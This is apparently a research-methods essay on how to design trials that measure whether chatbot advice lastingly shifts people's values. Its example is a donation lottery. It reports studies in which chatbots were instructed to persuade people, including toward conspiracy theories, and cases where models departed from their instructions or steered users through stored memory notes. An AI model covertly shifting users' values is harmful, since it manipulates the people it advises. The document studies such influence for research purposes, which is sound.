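| Experiment | Comparison | Same question before the advice? | Last measurement | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Advice for the other side | No | Minutes later | None |
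| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | The same people chatting about harmless topics | Yes | Two weeks later | None |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | A chatbot arguing for the other view | Yes, a week earlier | Two weeks later | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed AI-written text | Yes, after a different dilemma | One task later | Strangers' problems |
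| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A critical chatbot | No | Right after | Own past conflict |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | No | Two to three weeks later | Own decisions |
| Maier and colleagues | No advice, or a human advisor | Only in the advice groups | Right after | A share of £97 |

A single trial could include real stakes, a group that gets no advice, a baseline question for every group and a later follow-up, but none of these experiments had all four.

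### What each comparison group isolates

People who talk to a chatbot spend longer on a decision, read more about it and put their thoughts into words. Any of these could change their values, so what a trial shows depends on what the comparison group does instead.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Non-directive chat and no advice | The whole effect of consulting a neutral chatbot |
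| Non-directive chat and unrelated chat | The effect of discussing the decision |
| Non-directive chat and static text | The effect of being able to reply |
| Directive chat and non-directive chat | The effect of arguing for a side |
| Chatbot and human advisor | Whatever is specific to AI |

Comparing people who consult an AI with a no-advice group that decides immediately measures the whole effect of the consultation, including the effect of the extra minutes of thought. If the no-advice group instead writes about the decision for as long as a typical chat lasts, thinking time can no longer explain a difference between the groups.

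Static text is a good control only if both groups read similar content, and Rahman's groups did not. Researchers could instead give each person in the control group the transcript of another participant's chat about the same decision.

A control group that chats with the AI about an unrelated topic shows whether using a chatbot by itself changes people, for instance by improving their mood. This is the easiest control group to drop. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) left it out of the four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* because people in earlier studies who chatted about an unrelated topic had hardly changed their beliefs.

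A trial should randomly assign participants to one of two directive chatbots that favor opposite sides, so that regression to the mean affects both groups alike. Researchers can't tell which chatbot moved people by comparing only these two groups, so the trial also needs the non-directive group.

### One advisor per person

In *Brief chatbot interactions*, every student had both persuasive and harmless chats. This design needs fewer participants because each person serves as her own control, but it is poor at detecting a value shift. Someone whose values have changed carries the new values into her next harmless chat, which makes the effect of the persuasive chats look smaller than it is.

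Liu and Zhang (2026) work out the size of this bias in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. Suppose a persuasive chat raises ratings by 0.6 points and half of that effect remains in the next round, while a chat about pets has no lasting effect. Half the participants have the persuasive chat first and half have it second. The groups differ by 0.6 points in the first round but only 0.3 in the second, so averaging the rounds gives an estimate of 0.45 instead of 0.6.

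Researchers often test for such carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test has less power than the test for the effect itself, so it will often miss carryover, and that the two-step procedure usually produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. They still recommend giving people both conditions when there is a good reason to expect equal carryover in both orders. There is no such reason in an experiment on values, since a persuasive chat should have a more lasting effect than a chat about pets. Giving each person only one advisor avoids the problem.

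### A trial built on the donation lottery

Maier's £97 lottery is a good starting point because participants make a real choice and their answer is a number. In an extended version, each participant would discuss how much of the prize to give one recipient, such as a malaria charity, a hospice or a food bank, drawn at random from 20. Participants would then make that decision and ten others they had not discussed, with different recipients and terms. In some, for example, a sponsor would double whatever they gave. If a participant won, the researchers would carry out one of that person's decisions, picked at random, so any of them could count.

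The ten undiscussed decisions test for a value shift. If she has only learned that mosquito nets are cheap, her gift to the hospice shouldn't change. If she now cares more about other people relative to herself, she should give more to most recipients, and her recovered weights should shift toward others.

Chance would assign participants to one of six groups:

- writing about the decision alone
- reading the transcript of someone else's non-directive chat
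- a non-directive chat
- a chat with a chatbot that argues for giving more
- a chat with a chatbot that argues for keeping more
- a chat with a human advisor who has the same neutral instructions as the non-directive chatbot

This trial would measure generosity but provide little evidence about what people think grown children owe their parents. Researchers could give the same groups family dilemmas, but most of the choices would then be hypothetical.

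### Varying the presentation inside a live chat

The trial could also test the effect of presentation by varying three features of the non-directive chats. The chatbot could describe a charity's results as children who survive or children who die, discuss giving first or keeping first, and state the benefit as a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. A factorial design would have eight versions of the chat.

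However, a chatbot's advice may also change with the wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on choices with identical odds, described as gains or as losses. Loss wording shifted all seven towards the riskier option. The shift was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. If this happened in the trial, people who read about deaths would also get different recommendations, and researchers couldn't tell whether the wording or the advice had changed their choices.

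One solution is to hide the wording from the model. The model writes its reply with a blank where the statistic belongs, and a separate program fills in the randomly assigned version. This works less well as the chat goes on, because the participant may repeat the figure in her own words or ask for it to be stated the other way round. Researchers should therefore record how often each person saw each version.

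*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports the closest existing trial. Each of the 1,648 people in the final sample talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini. The chatbot first asked either easy questions about preferences, such as whether they liked pop music, or demanding questions that made them compare several artists' fees and ratings from memory. It then presented a decision in one of two or three randomly assigned wordings.

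For a gamble described in two ways, the framing effect after the easy questions was equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 60%, and may have been zero. After the demanding questions, it was equivalent to a rise from 50% to 83%. Describing an option as the existing arrangement also made people choose it more often in two of three problems, whether the earlier questions were easy or demanding. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a similar chatbot experiment in which this kind of wording raised the share choosing one of two academic jobs from 53% to 70%.

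These trials show that wording still affects choices when a chatbot presents the problem, and that a tiring conversation can strengthen the effect. But the chatbot only delivered a scripted problem, and participants didn't discuss the decision with it or get advice. Wise and colleagues came closer to testing real advice. Their chatbots gave everyone the same facts about defence spending and discussed them in terms of different values, though each chatbot also favoured a side.

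No published trial appears to have randomized the order of options or the risk format in a live conversation with an AI advisor. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI-written summary of product reviews influenced people's opinions more when it came before the reviews than after them, but participants could not reply to the summary.

Trials with human speakers show that a value shift can be detected. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004), interviewers telephoned 952 adults in Michigan and asked whether they would recommend a bone medicine to a friend. At first, 67% said yes. The share fell when the interviewer mentioned an added risk of breast cancer, and it fell further when the interviewer gave that risk as a relative figure. In *Impact of effectiveness information format on patient choice of therapy*, researchers in Denmark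 planned to study patients' real decisions about statins. They would train family doctors to explain the drugs' benefit in one of two randomly assigned formats.

### Checking what the chatbot did

Chatbots don't always follow their instructions. In Costello's fourth experiment, participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Three of the four models usually followed the instruction. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points out of 100 among people the chatbot was meant to convince. If the researchers hadn't checked the conversations, they might have concluded that arguing for a theory makes people believe it less.

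An AI judge read the chatbot's first substantive reply to check whether it had argued for its assigned side. The judge agreed with human coders 84% of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other. A trial on values should have the judge read the whole conversation, because a chatbot can start out neutral and take a side later.

Neutrality is harder to check than advocacy. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) counts an answer as directive only if two AI judges agree that it tells the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off, so an answer that sets out both sides fairly and then says "I'd give the money away" doesn't count. In the lottery trial, judges would need to answer a broader question, such as which way the reply leans, without knowing the participant's group. Researchers should also code some of the chats by hand. Maier and colleagues did this for a tenth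 of their chats and dropped five measures on which the AI and the human coder disagreed too often.

Excluding conversations in which the chatbot did not follow its instructions can bias the results. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in 15% of the conversations where it should have. The theories in these conversations may have been the easiest to refute. Excluding the people in these conversations from one group, but not similar people from the other, would make the groups different. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

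Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people but analysed only 336, because the others lost their connection, sent too few messages or didn't finish the questionnaire. If people are more likely to quit when a chatbot argues against their values, those who remain will seem easier to persuade than people in general.

### Whether to ask first

Trials are much more precise when they ask people for their choice both before and after the advice, rather than only after. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the two designs in six survey experiments. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 1,000 people if it asks only afterwards, but between 200 and 600 if it also asks beforehand, depending on how closely the two answers agree.

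The drawback is that the first question may change the result. It may draw attention to something people would otherwise have overlooked, reveal what the researchers are looking for, or commit people to their first answer.

Clifford and colleagues found no detectable bias of this kind. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) report a later, much larger test with 13,163 Americans. In six experiments, they randomly varied whether people answered the question beforehand. Asking first made the effects slightly but consistently smaller. They still recommend asking first in most cases, because a precise estimate that is slightly too low is usually closer to the truth than an imprecise one. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* adds the condition that the extra questions mustn't drive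 participants away.

These experiments asked about policies such as foreign aid. People may feel more bound by a plan to give away their own money, so the results may not carry over to the lottery.

### The Solomon four-group design

Researchers can measure the effect of asking by doing it for only half of the participants. This is the Solomon four-group design:

| | Asked first | Not asked first |
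|---|---|---|
| Advice | Plan, advice, decision | Advice, decision |
| No advice | Plan, decision | Decision |

The effect of advice is the difference between the rows. If it is the same in both columns, asking people for a plan first didn't change how they responded to advice. If advice raises gifts by £2 among people who stated a plan and by £6 among those who didn't, stating a plan probably made people less responsive to the advice.

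McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) reviewed ten trials of this kind for *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* The clearest sign of bias came from a Norwegian study that trained school students to teach their peers about sex. Among students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, 70% of those with the training and 51% of those without it had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among students who had not filled it in, the figures were 43% and 52%. The training seemed to work only for students who had first answered questions about their own behaviour. But one of the four groups had just 49 students, and six months later the pattern was no longer clear. The other trials found little or no sign of such bias, and the reviewers conclude that there is too little good evidence to say whether baseline questions bias trials.

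So the first question can strengthen an effect as well as weaken it. In the lottery, naming a sum might make people stick to it, or give them something definite to discuss with the advisor.

### How many people the trial needs

In Maier's trial, people who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.6 less than people without advice, and gifts had a standard deviation of about £24. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a trial needs

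people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² ÷ 4.6²

which is about 430. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

If everyone states a plan first, researchers need to account for only the variation in final gifts that the plans don't explain. In Maier's advice groups, the plans explained about 69% of the variation, so the trial would need 31% as many people as one without plans, or about 130 per group. Allowing for a few unusable answers, sensible targets are about 440 per group without plans and 140 with them. All of these figures are calculated from the published results, and Maier and colleagues don't report them.

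A Solomon design, in which half of each group states a plan before getting advice, needs an intermediate number of people. About 200 per group are enough if stating a plan doesn't change the effect of the advice. Six groups would take 1,200 people, plus another 200 to act as human advisors.

With these numbers and 200 people per group, the Solomon design would probably detect that stating a plan first had changed the effect of advice only if the change was at least about £11. That is more than twice the effect itself. Detecting a change of £4.6 would take more than 1,100 people per group. With 200 per group, the trial can therefore rule out a severe distortion but not a moderate one.

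The target of £4.6 is also uncertain, because it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero in Maier's trial. Researchers should choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, though halving the target quadruples the number of people needed in the trial.

### Why one decision is not enough

Even a very large trial about one charity would show only how advice affects gifts to that charity. An advisor's effect can vary greatly from case to case. Costello and colleagues compared people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory with people whose chatbot argued against it. The two groups ended up 39 points apart on the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job" and 18 points apart on the claim of a cover-up at Area 51.

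Researchers who want to generalize have to treat the decisions as a sample, just as they do the participants. Suppose the true effect of advice averages £4.6 but varies between recipients with a standard deviation of £5. The uncertainty from the choice of recipients is £5 divided by the square root of their number:

| Recipients | Standard error from the choice of recipients alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | £5.0 |
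| 3 | £2.9 |
| 20 | £1.1 |

Adding more participants does nothing to reduce these figures. The sample sizes above leave this uncertainty out, so they are minimums.

Rahman and colleagues used three dilemmas and adjusted for which one each person had. This makes the comparison between groups fair, but it treats those three dilemmas as the only ones of interest. A model that treats them as a sample from a larger set would give a much wider confidence interval, and three dilemmas are hardly enough to fit such a model. The dilemmas should also differ in kind, whereas Rahman's all had the same structure.

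### Testing for entrenchment

An agreeable advisor may entrench people in their plans without changing the average gift. To detect this, researchers can test whether plans predict final decisions more strongly with advice than without it:

final gift = a + b × plan + c × advice + d × (plan × advice)

Here "advice" is 1 for people who got advice and 0 for people who didn't. Without advice, the final gift rises by *b* pounds for each extra pound in the plan. With advice, it rises by *b* + *d* pounds. A positive *d* means advice keeps people closer to their original plans or pushes their gifts further apart, and a negative *d* means it brings their gifts closer together.

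Suppose two people plan to give £10 and £50. If they give £20 and £40 without advice, *b* is 0.5. If they give the £10 and £50 they planned after consulting an agreeable advisor, *b* + *d* is 1, so *d* is 0.5.

The test also needs plans from people who get no advice. If 100 people per group state a plan, and plans vary about as much as gifts do, the trial could detect a *d* of about 0.22. At that value, people whose plans are £40 apart would end up about £9 further apart than they would without advice.

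An advisor that disagrees with people can also entrench their views. Wise and colleagues found what they call a backfire effect: a third of conservatives hardened their original view when a chatbot argued for cutting defence spending, and more than half of liberals did so when it argued for an increase. But some people will give a more extreme answer the second time whatever happens in between, and the study had no group that answered twice without a chat. In the lottery trial, researchers could compare how many people moved away from the chatbot's side with how many moved the same way after writing alone.

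### When to measure again

The shift in Rahman's experiment had disappeared by the next task, while the effect of moral persuasion in Lyu's was still detectable after two weeks. A trial therefore needs at least three measurements: right after the advice, about two weeks later, and about three months later. The third is needed because political persuasion by chatbots has faded by more than half within a month. Each measurement should use new recipients so that people can't repeat what they gave before, and each needs its own prize to keep the stakes real.

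Answering repeatedly may itself change how people think about giving. Researchers could reduce this by asking some participants only at the end.

### Reversal tests

Researchers can also test how firmly people hold a new view by trying to undo it. Costello and colleagues did this for beliefs. In their first experiment, a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it from about 55 to 69 out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level.

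Costello and colleagues write that the correction more than undid the persuasion, and belief did end below its starting point. But a different group in the same experiment heard only the case against the theory, and their belief fell by 12 points. If the persuasion had left no trace, people who then heard a rebuttal might have ended up as low as that group, but their belief was about 6 points higher. The second experiment shows a similar gap of nearly 10 points. Some of the persuasion may have survived, or the rebuttals may have been weaker because they had to correct specific claims, while the other chatbot could attack the theory as a whole.

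A reversal test on values should include that comparison from the beginning. After the first chatbot argues for giving more, a second chatbot would present the best case for keeping more. Some people from the writing group would hear only the second chatbot. If both groups then give the same amount, the first chat had no lasting effect. If the people who heard both arguments give more than those who heard only the second, part of the shift persisted after the counterargument.

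Reversal is also likely to be harder to interpret for values than for beliefs. A chatbot can show that a document is fake, but the claim that people owe more to strangers isn't false in that way. If someone returns to her old view after hearing the other side, she may have corrected a mistake, or she may have followed whichever advisor spoke last. Asking her again a week later, without another argument, would help separate these explanations.

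### Months of use

A single session can't show what months of regular advice add up to. Much depends on how quickly each effect fades. If every conversation shifts someone's values by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, and a fixed share of the total shift fades before the next one, the total levels off at

0.1 ÷ share that fades

If 80% fades between conversations, the shift never exceeds about 0.13 standard deviations. If only 20% fades, it approaches 0.5. (The figures are made up, and people may also get used to the advice and respond less each time.)

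The advice can change too, because many chatbots store what they learn about a user. *Remembered as Brief* found that models almost never decided for the user when the stored notes were neutral. They did so more often when the notes said the user liked short answers, and most often when the notes contained a planted preference. Someone who once mentioned putting her career first might get advice shaped by that remark months later without knowing why. Trials that start with an empty memory, as they usually do, can't detect this.

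A longer trial could recruit people who already ask chatbots for advice and randomly assign them to one of two versions for three months. One version could raise the interests of other people affected by each decision, while the other would follow its usual instructions. Participants would bring their own problems and answer a short set of choice questions every month. The two versions would have to be about equally pleasant to use, because if people abandoned one, any difference between the groups would partly reflect how much each group had used its chatbot.

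### Consent and concealment

Researchers who test persuasion have to decide what to tell participants. The students in *Brief chatbot interactions* didn't know that the chatbot had been instructed to change their ratings. Rahman's participants learned at the start that the study was about giving advice, and only at the end that it was about changes in their values. They could then withdraw their data. Wise and colleagues told participants after the experiment that it was about how they respond to the actions of others, which didn't make clear that a chatbot had tried to sway them. Maier and colleagues deceived nobody, but neither of their advisors was secretly arguing for a side.

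People who know about an influence may resist it less than the usual argument for concealment assumes. Defaults in advance directives kept more than half of their effect when people knew about them, and warnings did not weaken slanted autocomplete suggestions. A trial could test this by telling a random half of the people in the directive groups which side their chatbot would argue for. If those people shifted about as much as the others, later trials would have little reason to conceal the chatbot's side.

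Participants can agree to the general risk even when the trial conceals which advisors are biased. Costello's consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. A form for the lottery trial could say that some advisors argue for one side and that participants will learn which ones after the final measurement. People could then refuse if they didn't want an advisor that might not be neutral.

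The hardest question is when to give participants the full explanation, because testing how long the effect lasts means withholding it for three months. The delay is easier to justify when only a lottery prize is at stake than when people are deciding whether to leave a parent or end a marriage. In studies of family decisions like these, researchers should use only non-directive advisors.

It is also unclear what a debriefing about values should contain. Costello's corrections left people more sceptical of conspiracy theories than before, and few people would object to that. But if a debriefing after the lottery trial left people more or less generous than when they arrived, the researchers would have replaced one shift that participants hadn't asked for with another. The safest course is probably to tell participants which side their chatbot took, show them the best short case for each side,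 and measure their choices again.
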